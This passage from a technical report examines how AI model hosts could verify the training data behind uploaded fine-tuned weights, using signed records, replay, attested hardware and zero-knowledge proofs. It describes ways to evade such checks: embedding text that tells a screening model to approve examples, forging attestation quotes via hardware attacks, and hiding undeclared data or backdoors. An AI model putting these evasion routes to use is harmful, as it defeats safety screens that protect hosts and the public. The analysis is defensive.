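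An adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model can train on a single graphics processor, which avoids traffic between several. Asad and Grunseid tested single processors only on inference, where the slowdown ranged from under 1% to 39%. The slowdown was worst with software that made the graphics processor wait while each new token traveled back to the main processor. Training runs long calculations between transfers, so its slowdown should be nearer the low end of that range, but a host would want to measure it.

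Using one graphics processor also simplifies the evidence. When several graphics processors exchange data through NVIDIA's switches, the customer's attestation doesn't cover how the switches route the data, according to *The Serialized Bridge*.

### Screening data that the host never sees

Some customers, perhaps including hospitals that fine-tune models on patient notes, can't show a host their data. PAL\*M accepts new measuring programs, so one could instead run the host's screening model over the dataset inside the virtual machine. The quote would then contain the dataset's hash, the screening model's hash and the verdict. When an adapter arrives with a training quote that lists the same dataset hash, the host knows that the data passed, without having received any of it.

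Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a more general system of this kind, in which a language model inside protected hardware answers questions about private documents. They warn that the hardware alone does not keep the documents private, because the model's answers can reveal their contents. They train the model to avoid such leaks and add a monitor that rewords risky answers. Privacy is easier to protect in a screen, which can return "pass" or "fail" and perhaps a category such as violence. If the host wants written reasons for each rejection, it will need something like their monitor.

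The host gives up some control in exchange. An uploader could put text into the examples that tells the screening model to approve them, and nobody at the host would read it. An uploader could also reword a rejected dataset until it passes, so the host should limit the number of attempts. The host should also encrypt the screening model so that only an approved virtual machine can open it. Otherwise the uploader could copy the model and test datasets on it in private. When the host improves its screen, it can't simply rescreen old datasets, because it has only their hashes.

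### Chaining attestations

The file that the host finally serves may not be the one that came out of training. The uploader may merge the adapter into the base model, then quantize the result, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Each step changes the digest. PAL\*M can attest such steps separately, and the hashes connect them:

```
screen:     dataset D               ->  verdict "pass"
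tokenize:   dataset D               ->  dataset D2
fine-tune:  base model, D2          ->  adapter A
merge:      base model, A           ->  merged model M
quantize:   M                       ->  served file S
```

The host checks every quote and confirms that each step's input has the same hash as the output it supposedly came from. The steps can run on different days and different machines. Quantizing the Llama model took 813 seconds with PAL\*M and 774 without it, and most of the extra time went to hashing the models. Chantasantitam and colleagues did not implement merging, but someone could add it in the same way as a screen.

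The host also has to trace every model and adapter in the chain back to a publisher's release or an earlier approved quote. Otherwise, an attested run on harmless data could start from an adapter that the uploader trained on undeclared data. Every dataset used in the chain also needs a passing verdict.

### When the uploader owns the machine

PAL\*M's security analysis excludes physical attacks on the hardware. It also excludes side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. A side channel that leaked the signing key would defeat a proof of training data, since anyone with the key can forge quotes. Leaking the dataset would be harmless here, because the uploader already has it.

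In September and October 2025, three attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server could break these protections. According to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*, the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's counterpart to TDX, SEV-SNP. They worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap attackers obtained a signing key and forged SGX quotes that passed Intel's verification software.

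The third attack, TEE.fail, works on current servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, describe what they achieved with equipment that cost less than $1,000:

- They extracted an attestation key from a TDX machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign false quotes on any processor.
- They passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran jobs on a graphics processor with no protection at all.
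- They extracted secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

The first two results completely defeat PAL\*M's evidence. An uploader with such a key could train on anything, on any computer, then sign a quote that lists the approved image, the 51,200 screened examples and the hash of the uploaded adapter. Every comparison in the host's table would succeed. The uploader only has to fill in the right hashes, which is much easier than forging a training record for replay, where the listed batches have to reproduce the recorded weights.

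Neither chipmaker plans to fix this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies had responded the same way to Battering RAM and WireTap. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't repair existing processors with an update, because the weakness is in how the hardware encrypts memory.

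In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) rejects the chipmakers' defense, arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. The chipmakers can answer that they designed their server products for data centers, where the operator guards the hardware. The dispute hardly matters to a model host, because it needs protection against the machine's owner, which the manufacturers have said in writing they don't provide.

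Some attacks don't require opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using only software. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from that secret, so an attacker who has it could forge a report that lists a vulnerable machine as up to date. A host can refuse reports from that generation, but it would have to keep following the research and be ready to refuse reports from other processors too.

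### Moving the run to a data center

These attacks are much harder for an uploader who rents the server. Cloud companies use guards and locked doors to keep customers away from the hardware, and they have a reputation to lose if their staff tamper with the hardware. But an ordinary quote doesn't show the host where the processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proving what code is running from proving where it is running.

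A second signature can come from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many servers that records which software the server started. If the cloud company certifies its TPMs, this signature shows that the server belongs to that company. The host must then make sure that both signatures come from the same server. Otherwise, an uploader could pair an attestation quote from a machine at home with a TPM signature from a rented server.

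Rezabek and colleagues prevent this by requiring the startup measurements that appear in both the TPM record and the TDX quote to match. On a server whose hypervisor the customer controls, the virtual machine also puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into its quote, and the TPM releases that key only if the server started with the expected software. They tested the scheme on TDX servers in Google's cloud and proved that it stops an attacker who controls all the software outside the virtual machine. The proof assumes that nobody at the cloud company tampers with the hardware.

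The evidence a host should ask for therefore depends on where the training ran:

| | Customer's own server | Rented virtual machine | Rented whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hypervisor | Uploader | Cloud company | Uploader |
| Who can touch the hardware | Uploader | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Can the uploader carry out TEE.fail? | Yes | Only with inside help | Only with inside help |
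| Evidence of location | None | Cloud company's signature | TPM signature tied to the quote |

Not all cloud companies provide the signature in the last row. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares them. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in its cloud. When the post appeared, Google did this for a more restricted service that runs customers' containers (packaged programs), but not for its standard confidential virtual machines. Smaller companies that rent out whole TDX servers, such as OVH and OpenMetal, offered nothing comparable, so a quote from one of their servers looks the same as one from a server in someone's home. Intel has designed a standard way for any operator to sign for the processors it holds, but had not yet released the tools.

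The post also criticizes Azure because outsiders can't confirm what Microsoft's software layer does beneath the customer's system. This matters to the post's readers, who want blockchain networks that don't depend on any one company. A host has less reason to worry, because it wants protection from the uploader, and Microsoft has little to gain by helping a customer evade another company's data screen.

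Until more operators sign, a host could keep a list of individual processors it knows are in secure buildings and reject quotes from all others. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists and say that several blockchain projects are building them. The host would have to keep the list current, because a processor that leaves the data center may end up with someone who can attack it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the operator erases a processor's keys before it leaves.

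Requiring training to take place in an approved data center would still exclude some honest customers, including those that aren't allowed to move their data off their own premises. They could run PAL\*M on their own servers, but the host would be relying on their honesty, much as it does with a signed manifest.

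## Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof works no matter who owns the machine, so it could also serve customers who must train on their own premises. The uploader trains the adapter and computes a proof, which the host checks with mathematics alone. "Zero-knowledge" means the host learns nothing from the proof except that the statement being proved is true.

Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts the text. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how each trained weight affected the error. In the update, it adjusts those weights. A proof of fine-tuning covers all three parts of every step, on data and weights the uploader has committed to. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *VeriLoRA* what they believe is the first system to do this for adapters on large language models.

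If the proof covers all 800 steps in the example, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, the uploader can't slip in a batch of undeclared examples. Unlike with forged training records, extra computation doesn't help. To prove a false statement, the uploader would have to be extremely lucky or break the commitment scheme. In VeriLoRA, breaking the scheme means solving the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve, which nobody knows how to do with existing computers.

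### How the host checks a calculation it can't see

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which is about 2²⁵⁴ in VeriLoRA. The uploader expresses a training step as equations relating such numbers, and four techniques let the host check the equations without seeing the numbers.

The first is a polynomial commitment, which fixes a list of numbers and lets the uploader answer questions about the whole list. Suppose three weights are 3, 5 and 2. The uploader treats them as the polynomial f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² and publishes a short commitment to it. The host asks for the value at x = 4, and the uploader answers 55. If that is right, f(x) − 55 divides evenly by x − 4:

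2x² + 5x − 52 = (x − 4)(2x + 13)

The uploader also commits to the quotient, 2x + 13. In a common scheme called KZG, the host uses the two commitments to check this equation at a secret point built into the system's public parameters. If the uploader had answered 56, no such quotient would exist. Zero-knowledge versions also hide the answer.

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol checks a long sum in a few short rounds. For example, the product of the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (5, 6, 7, 8) is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. If we label the four positions with two binary digits, u and v, the row is a(u, v) = 1 + 2u + v and the column is b(u, v) = 5 + 2u + v.

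1. The uploader adds up the products over v only and sends the result, g(u) = 17 + 28u + 8u². The host checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70.
2. The host picks a random value for u, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 173.
3. The uploader sends the product with u fixed at 3, which is h(v) = 77 + 18v + v². The host checks that h(0) + h(1) = 173.
4. The host picks a random value for v, say 2, and calculates h(2) = 117. From the commitments to the row and column, it learns that a(3, 2) = 9 and b(3, 2) = 13, and 9 × 13 is indeed 117.

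An uploader who claimed that the sum was 71 would have to send a false g. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, so the false one would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random u. The uploader would then have to defend that wrong value in the next round, and the commitments would expose it at the end. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. To check a whole matrix, the host tests one random combination of its entries. In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of the uploader's earlier messages, so the host doesn't have to take part while the uploader computes the proof.

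Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials, don't reduce neatly to sums and products. For these, the two sides agree on a table of allowed inputs and outputs. A table of rounded values of eˣ might contain the pairs (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 7) and (3, 20). The host picks a random multiplier, say 10, and turns each pair into the single number input + 10 × output, which gives 10, 31, 72 and 203. If the model needed the exponentials of 2, 0 and 2, the uploader's secret list is 72, 10, 72. The uploader commits to this list and to how often it uses each table entry, and the host checks the following equation for a random β:

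1/(β + 72) + 1/(β + 10) + 1/(β + 72) = 1/(β + 10) + 2/(β + 72)

The left side comes from the secret list and the right side from the public table. If the uploader had used 8 as the exponential of 2, 82 would appear on the left, and no entry in the table could balance it. VeriLoRA uses tables with 65,536 entries and splits larger inputs into several digits.

Folding combines many checks into one. Suppose two equations each have an error that should be zero. The host picks a random r and checks only that error₁ + r × error₂ = 0. If the errors are 6 and 5, this holds for only one value of r out of about 2²⁵⁴. Similarly, the uploader can merge a proof that step 1 led from weights A to weights B with a proof that step 2 led from B to C, giving one proof that training led from A to C. Merging in pairs could reduce 800 step proofs to one in ten rounds.

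### From logistic regression to language models

Early systems proved only part of the training or handled only simple models. VeriML, as Liao and colleagues describe it, has the trainer commit to intermediate states and prove randomly chosen steps, so false steps could go unchecked. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. zkDL extended proofs to deep networks and, according to Liao and colleagues, needed less than a minute for image networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, published in 2024, also combined the proofs of successive steps, so the final proof stays short however long training lasts. It took more than ten minutes to prove each step on a network with 10 million weights.

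VeriLoRA handles far larger models because most of their weights stay frozen. Liao and colleagues tested it on six models using a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving one step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. They describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but their figures suggest a smaller gap for the smallest model, for which an ordinary step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took 137 times as long.

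Committing to the base model takes another 156 to 554 seconds, but only once per model. A host could do this itself for each base model it supports, which would also prevent uploaders from starting with a tampered copy.

VeriLoRA doesn't yet cover typical fine-tuning. It trains adapters for only one matrix in each layer and uses plain gradient descent. Customers often adapt more matrices and use AdamW, which keeps running averages that the proof would also have to cover.

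### Where the time and memory go

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) times each part of VeriLoRA and five other proof systems. VeriLoRA is slow partly because it uses numbers of about 250 bits. Each multiplication takes many smaller ones, and the graphics processor's special units for multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers usually sit idle.

The uploader also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the software handles one layer at a time.

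The length of the training text determines which part takes the most time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, answering questions about the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Answering questions about the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds with 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds with 2,048. Table lookups took between 27% and 39% of the time in VeriLoRA's runs.

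A step of the 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes of memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte processor. On the 80-gigabyte version, the step took 327 seconds.

Proof generation has no single bottleneck that better hardware could remove. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made sumcheck, one part of the proof, almost eight times as fast but sped up the whole proof by a factor of only 1.27 to 1.64. Their own four software changes to zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's answers, reduced proving time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them image networks.

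### How long the example would take

Liao and colleagues measured 122 to 249 seconds per step, with one training example in each step. The example run has 800 steps of 64 examples each. At that rate, all 51,200 examples would take 72 to 148 days on one graphics processor.

They don't report how long their training example was. The measurements by Xia and colleagues allow a better estimate, because they give times for several text lengths. Their 7-billion-parameter model is close in size to the one in the example:

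| Tokens per example | Time to prove one example | Time for 51,200 examples on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 seconds | 23 days |
| 512 | 76 seconds | 45 days |
| 2,048 | 253 seconds | 150 days |

Chantasantitam and colleagues' adapter run in attested hardware used almost the same number of examples and took about four and a half hours. The uploader could prove different steps in parallel, so 64 processors might finish the 512-token case in less than a day, but the total processor time would stay the same. If the 64 examples in a batch could share one check of the frozen weights, that total would fall from 45 days to about 38.

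However, these estimates may be much too low. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step of the 7-billion-parameter model, which implies that an ordinary step takes 8 to 23 milliseconds. Liao and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds. This difference could arise if Xia and colleagues measured only one of the model's 32 layers. Their zkLLM times do cover a single layer, and the commitment checks for that layer took about 12 seconds, close to the 11.5 seconds for VeriLoRA's frozen weights. If VeriLoRA's times also cover one layer, the 512-token run would take about four years on one processor.

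Checking the proof is slow too, because VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for each step. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Liao and colleagues needed 1.87 seconds to verify a step that took 0.89 seconds to run. A host that already has the data would do better to repeat the training with software that gives identical results on every machine. The proof is useful mainly when the host can't see the data, or if folding makes checking much faster.

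### Adding data rules to the proof

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines folding with rules about the data. Its system, VFT, starts with a Merkle tree whose entries include each example's source, license and preprocessing method. The proof shows that every training example is in this tree and that AdamW updated the adapter with the declared settings. It can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples per epoch.

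The uploader can keep the choice of examples secret or derive it from a public seed. The public seed is better for a host, because quotas only set upper limits, so an uploader could still skip examples. If the host supplies the seed, the uploader has to use the examples the seed selects.

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with 2,048 tokens per example and 64 examples per batch. They used a server with two to four 80-gigabyte processors. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than 0.2 seconds. At 31.2 seconds per step, the 800-step example would take about seven hours.

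A host shouldn't plan around that figure, because Akgül and colleagues don't say how large their model was. Per training example, VFT would be about 500 times as fast as VeriLoRA was with 2,048 tokens, which might mean that their model was very small. Some of their other numbers conflict. The quotas allow at most 15,600 examples per epoch, but an epoch of 10,000 steps with 64 examples each would use 640,000. They nevertheless report no quota violations.

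VFT also shares a problem with replay. To allow for approximations, it accepts any new weight within a small range around the calculated one. An uploader could choose the most useful value in that range at every step, much as Su and colleagues' attacker did with the replay tolerance. Akgül and colleagues showed that the proof fails if someone changes the learning rate or an optimizer setting, but that doesn't establish whether small, deliberate changes within the range could add up.

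### Proving less than the training

Because proving every training step takes so much computation, some systems prove something easier. For example, zkLLMPoT proves how well finished weights perform on inputs that an auditor chooses, which doesn't establish what data the weights were trained on. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to show that a model was trained on an approved dataset without proving the training process itself, and reports generating proofs in under a second.

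In this scheme, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of the dataset, including the root of a hash tree over its records. The company that trains the model subtracts the base model's weights from the finished ones, layer by layer. It then derives a list of pseudorandom numbers from secret values used in its commitments to the description and signature. It multiplies each weight difference by the matching number and adds up the results. The proof shows that the signature is valid and that the company did this arithmetic correctly.

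The proof doesn't depend on how the company got the finished weights. Suppose honest training on the approved data changed three weights by 2, −1 and 4, and the pseudorandom numbers are 3, 5 and 1. The sum is 6 − 5 + 4 = 5. If training on forbidden data instead changed them by 7, 0 and −2, the sum is 21 + 0 − 2 = 19. Both sums are correct for their weights, so both proofs are valid. The verifier can't tell that 19 is suspicious, because only someone who had trained on the approved data would know to expect 5.

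The equations in a ZKPROV proof tie a particular set of weights to a signed description, much like a signed manifest, but ZKPROV keeps the data and weights private. Namazi and colleagues say that a valid proof implies the approved dataset influenced the model, and that it stops a dishonest company from using other data. The equations don't support either claim.

### What the host still has to check

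Even a proof of every training step applies only to the arithmetic inside the proof system. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, which can represent very small values precisely. VFT uses fixed-point numbers with a default step of 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, so a weight change of 0.00002 would round to zero. An uploader therefore can't train an adapter in the usual way and prove the training afterward, because the finished weights won't satisfy the proof's equations. The uploader has to submit the weights from the fixed-point run, which may be slightly worse. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%.

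As with a training record, the host also has to check the starting adapter and the final file. VeriLoRA proves only that training led from one committed adapter to another, so the uploader would have to reveal the starting adapter. The host would then compute the commitment to the uploaded file and compare it with the final commitment in the proof.

A mistake in the software can undo the mathematical guarantee. When Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM, they found that a proof would still pass after someone changed the model's weights, because the code didn't connect the weights to the claim. A host should have experts audit the code before relying on any of these systems.

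Finally, the committed data can be harmful even if the proof is valid. If the host hasn't seen the data, the uploader would need a second proof that every record passed the host's screening model. Proving this for 51,200 records of 500 tokens would take almost four months on one processor at zkLLM's published speed of about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model.

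## What each method costs and who could comply

Whichever method it chooses, the host covers two of the four links itself. It signs the root of the dataset it screened, and it hashes the weights again just before serving them. The methods differ in how well they cover the links from the dataset to the run and from the run to the weights:

| | Signed records | Replay | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
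|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the uploader reveals | Digests, settings, identity | Data, settings and usually checkpoints | Digests and settings | Commitments, settings, starting adapter |
| Extra cost to the uploader | Under 1% of training time | 13% to 50% for repeatable training, plus storage | Under 2% for measurements, plus the slowdown from confidential mode | Weeks to years of processor time |
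| Extra cost to the host | Seconds | From a few percent of the training to all of it | Seconds, plus upkeep of an approved image | Possibly days, if each step has its own proof |
| Hardware | Any | Matching chips, or software that gives identical results on all chips | Processors with a confidential mode, in a guarded building | A large graphics processor |
| Whom the host must trust | The uploader | Nobody, if it reruns every step | The chipmakers and the data center's operator | The designers of the cryptography and the proof software |
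| The two middle links | Claimed | Checked for the replayed steps | Covered, if nobody has broken into the hardware | Covered |

Signed records take little compute because the software only has to hash files. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues hashed the complete training state at every step, and this still added less than 1% to training time.

Most of the uploader's extra work for replay comes from making the training repeatable. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues measured a total slowdown of 13% with texts of 512 tokens and 50% with 2,048. Spot checks also save less time on a short run than one would expect from the number of sampled steps, because the auditor has to replay each one from an earlier checkpoint. In one audit of a 100-step run, the auditor drew ten steps at random and found a false report on the eighth one it checked. By then it had replayed 34 steps, which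 took 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time.

Xia and colleagues found that verifying a VeriLoRA zero-knowledge proof took 14% to 31% as long as generating it. If generating the proofs for the example took 45 days, checking them would take 6 to 14 days.

### Letting the host do the training

The host could avoid all this by refusing finished weights and training the adapter itself. The customer would supply the data and settings, and the host would screen the data before training, so it would know all four links firsthand. Together AI already offers both uploading and training. It registers most of the adapters trained on its platform itself, so customers don't have to upload them.

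The training is also cheap. The similar adapter run by Chantasantitam and colleagues took about four and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A separate index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gave $2.82. At the two October prices, the example costs $12 to $16:

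| Route | Processor time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The host trains the adapter | 4.5 hours | $12 to $16 |
| The uploader trains it in attested hardware | 4.5 hours | $12 to $16 |
| The uploader trains it repeatably and the host reruns every step | 10 to 13 hours | $28 to $47 |
| The uploader generates a zero-knowledge proof | 45 days | $3,000 to $3,800 |

These are rental prices, so a host would charge more to cover its staff, the screening and idle machines. The time in the first two rows comes from a machine in confidential mode, so ordinary training should be slightly faster. PAL\*M's measurements add about two cents. The last row assumes 512 tokens per example and H100 prices, although the proof times come from an older processor. Those times may cover only one of the model's layers, in which case the proof would cost about $100,000.

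A full replay is hard to justify at these prices. If the results match, the host ends up with its own copy of the adapter, so it could have trained the adapter in the first place and skipped the upload. The customer gains only the assurance that the host will serve exactly the weights the customer already tested.

Most customers train several versions before they settle on one, but the host has to train only the last. Customers could experiment on their own machines and then send the host the data and settings they chose. Because of rounding differences, the host's adapter would not be identical to theirs, so they would have to test it too.

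If the host runs the training, the customer has to trust the host to use the right data and settings, rather than the other way around. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a dishonest host could do, including delivering a cheaper service than promised and planting a backdoor. The paper proposes that the host send the customer hashes of intermediate results during training. The customer later picks small parts of the run, and a trusted execution environment on the host's side recomputes them. This works even if the host keeps the weights secret. A business that already trusts the host to run its model may not need this check.

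### When a proof is still worth having

**Confidential data.** A hospital may not be allowed to show a host its patient notes. If it can use a cloud company's servers, attested hardware is the obvious choice, since it adds little to the price and can run the host's screening checks without revealing the data. The host could also do the training itself on such hardware, if the hospital encrypts the data so that only the approved program can read them. The hospital would then have to worry about physical attacks, because the host might own the machine.

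If the data can't leave the hospital, only a zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hospital. Proving the screening would add roughly $7,600 to the cost of proving the training, so the hospital would pay more than $10,000 to certify a $12 adapter. It would do better to run the model on its own machines or accept whatever limits the host places on unproven weights.

One advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that they can let someone examine the data again later without seeing it. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request the result of any calculation on the committed data. A host that improved its screen could therefore rescreen an old dataset, provided the uploader still had the data and was willing to compute another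 proof.

A very large run, such as fine-tuning a large model for 10,000 processor-hours on the customer's own cluster, would cost $27,400 at the lower rental price. Having the host train the model from the start would not use more computation, but the host may lack the spare capacity, and the customer has already paid for its cluster. Training a second time at the host would cost another $27,400. Attestation would be much cheaper, because confidential mode would add only $3,600 to $6,600 if the slowdown of 13% to 24% measured on eight processors also held for the cluster. However, the cluster would have to be in a guarded data center whose operator the host trusts.

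Replaying 1% of the steps would cost the host only a few hundred dollars, but it would probably miss 100 examples slipped into two batches.

**Secret or unsupported methods.** If the host simply doesn't offer a training method, it can review the customer's program once, build an approved image from it and let other customers use it too. The customer could then train on attested hardware or on the host's machines.

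A secret method is harder to accommodate. Replay requires the program, and an attestation is worth little if the host can't read the attested code. The host could run the secret program without network access, so that it can read only the screened data, but unscreened examples could be hidden in the program. 100 examples of 500 tokens each take up only about 200 kilobytes as text. The host would therefore need to strictly limit the program's size or have the code read by an independent reviewer whom both sides trust.

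### Weights that can't be proved

Some honest customers can't supply a proof, no matter how much they spend. The host can refuse their weights, test them more thoroughly, or accept them with limits. Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* explains how customers can publish an uploaded model for anyone with an account to deploy. A host could withhold that option from models without a proof, filter their answers, and block their access to tools that send messages or run code.

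#### Weights trained before the rule

Most people keep the finished weights and perhaps the data, but not the full checkpoints that a replay needs. Nobody can add an attestation after training.

If the host refuses old weights, a customer with an adapter like the one in the example could retrain it for $12 to $16. But a bank that spent months validating the old adapter would also have to validate the new one, which could cost far more than the training. Customers who have deleted the data, perhaps because a license expired, could not retrain.

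The host could instead exempt old weights, but it would then need evidence of their age, because otherwise any uploader could claim that a new adapter was old. Before it announces the rule, it should record the digests of all the models it already serves. For models stored elsewhere, it could accept a transparency log entry from before the announcement. An exempt model may still have been trained on undeclared data, so the host should test the widely used ones first.

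#### Adapters from public repositories

A customer who downloads an adapter has no training record, and the person who trained it may be anonymous or unreachable. Hosts support the use of downloaded adapters. Together AI can import one directly from Hugging Face, and Cloudflare maintains a list of compatible public adapters on the site.

Refusing downloaded adapters would punish customers who did nothing wrong. Exempting them would make the rule easy to evade, because an uploader could publish an adapter under another name and then claim to have found it. The best option is probably a list of approved digests. Copies of the same file have the same digest, so the host has to test each adapter only once, and popular adapters would justify thorough tests. Customers who want a rare one would have to wait, pay for the tests or accept limits.

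#### Merged models

People often combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. For example, if a weight is 3 in one model and 5 in another, an equal mix of the two sets it to 4. The host can repeat this arithmetic in minutes, so a merged model needs no training proof of its own if every model that went into it has one.

The host also has to restrict the recipe, because an uploader who could choose a separate multiplier for every weight could turn two approved models into almost any other model. For example, the uploader could get 9 from the weights above by computing 3 × 5 − 2 × 3. Limiting the recipe to a few multipliers for the whole model gives the uploader much less freedom to do this.

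Many merges include a public model without a proof, or another merge whose recipe nobody wrote down. Refusing these would exclude much of what hobbyists make. The host could accept them under the same limits as an unproven adapter, or ask the customer to rebuild the merge from approved models, which takes little computation but may give a worse result. If the merge is only an adapter merged into its base model, the host can ask for the original adapter.

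#### Distributed runs

When many machines share a training run, each one sees only part of the data and constantly exchanges results with the others. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine attest to its share of the data. The host can then combine the shares' hashes into one hash for the whole dataset. They leave open how to deal with corrupted machines and how to verify so many attestations. One unprotected machine could send the others updates calculated from undeclared examples, so the host would need an attestation from every machine.

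The method by Jin and colleagues has lower hardware requirements. It divides a run into blocks, such as four layers of the model over three training steps, and records the values that enter and leave each block, so a verifier can recompute one block without loading the whole model. A host that has the data could do this on its own machines. However, the method tolerates small numerical differences and checks only a sample, so it has the same weaknesses as other spot checks.

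Requiring full attestation would force honest customers to rent suitable machines from a single provider. Volunteers who train a model together on home computers couldn't comply, so the host would have to either restrict their model or refuse it.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers during training, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers don't exist before the run, so the host can't screen them in advance. It can screen the prompts, but harmless prompts are weak evidence of harmless training, because an uploader could ask ordinary medical questions and reward dangerous advice.

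The host would therefore have to approve the scoring program and require attested hardware or a replay to show that the run used that program. A replay would also have to reproduce the model's answers exactly, which may be impossible if the model used live websites or other outside tools.

A log of the answers can be screened after the run, but the screen has to take the scores into account. If a model learned to refuse dangerous requests, its log may contain many dangerous answers, all with low scores. A screen that ignored the scores would reject that log, even though the training discouraged those answers.

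A host could offer a set of approved scoring programs, such as ones that check mathematical answers or run software tests. Customers with their own scoring models would face a review, more tests of the finished model, or refusal. This would heavily burden companies whose scoring method is the main thing they have developed.

### What hosts and laws require now

The import rules of three large services, Together AI, Fireworks AI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), don't require evidence of how uploaded weights were trained. Together AI rejects uploads with an unsupported base model, layer type or adapter rank. Fireworks AI requires certain files and an adapter rank between 4 and 64. In *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, AWS sets rules on architecture, file format and size, and tells customers to comply with the model's license. Microsoft screens the data when it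 does the fine-tuning itself, but it also invites customers to upload weights "trained elsewhere".

The best-known laws on training data require developers to describe it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their datasets. Neither law, as passed, requires them to prove that a model was trained on the data they describe. A legislature that wanted to require proof would have no settled method to prescribe, because Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data and proof-of-learning as open problems.

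### Whether uploaders would go elsewhere

If only one host demanded proof, it would probably lose some customers. Hosts accept the same common file formats, so a customer it turned away could upload the same adapter to another host that day. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* and DigitalOcean's *How to Import Your Own Models (BYOM)* describe two more services that accept customers' models. An uploader could also run the 8-billion-parameter model without a host by renting a single H100, which costs about $2,000 a month around the clock at October's price.

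Customers with something to hide would be the first to leave, so the rule could still protect the host and its other customers. It would protect the public much less if those who left ran the same models elsewhere. Honest customers might leave too if complying took days of engineering work, but fewer would have reason to if the host offered to train the adapter for a few dollars more than the rental price.

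Some hosts' requirements could affect more than their own customers. Microsoft deploys imported weights through Fireworks AI, so a proof requirement at Fireworks could also apply to Microsoft's customers. A host could require proof for published models first, because their makers want to reach the host's other customers and would lose that access by leaving. Customers who keep their models private could still upload without proof, under the limits for unproven weights.

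## Why a true record does not make a model safe

Suppose a customer has met every demand and the proof is perfect. The host knows for certain that the example adapter came from 800 steps of training on the 51,200 declared examples, starting from a clean base model. It would like to reason as follows:

1. These weights came from this dataset.
2. This dataset passed the screen.
3. So the model is safe to serve.

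The proof establishes the first line, and the host's own signed verdict establishes the second. The third follows only if training on acceptable examples always results in a model that behaves acceptably, and experiments since 2023 have shown that it doesn't.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

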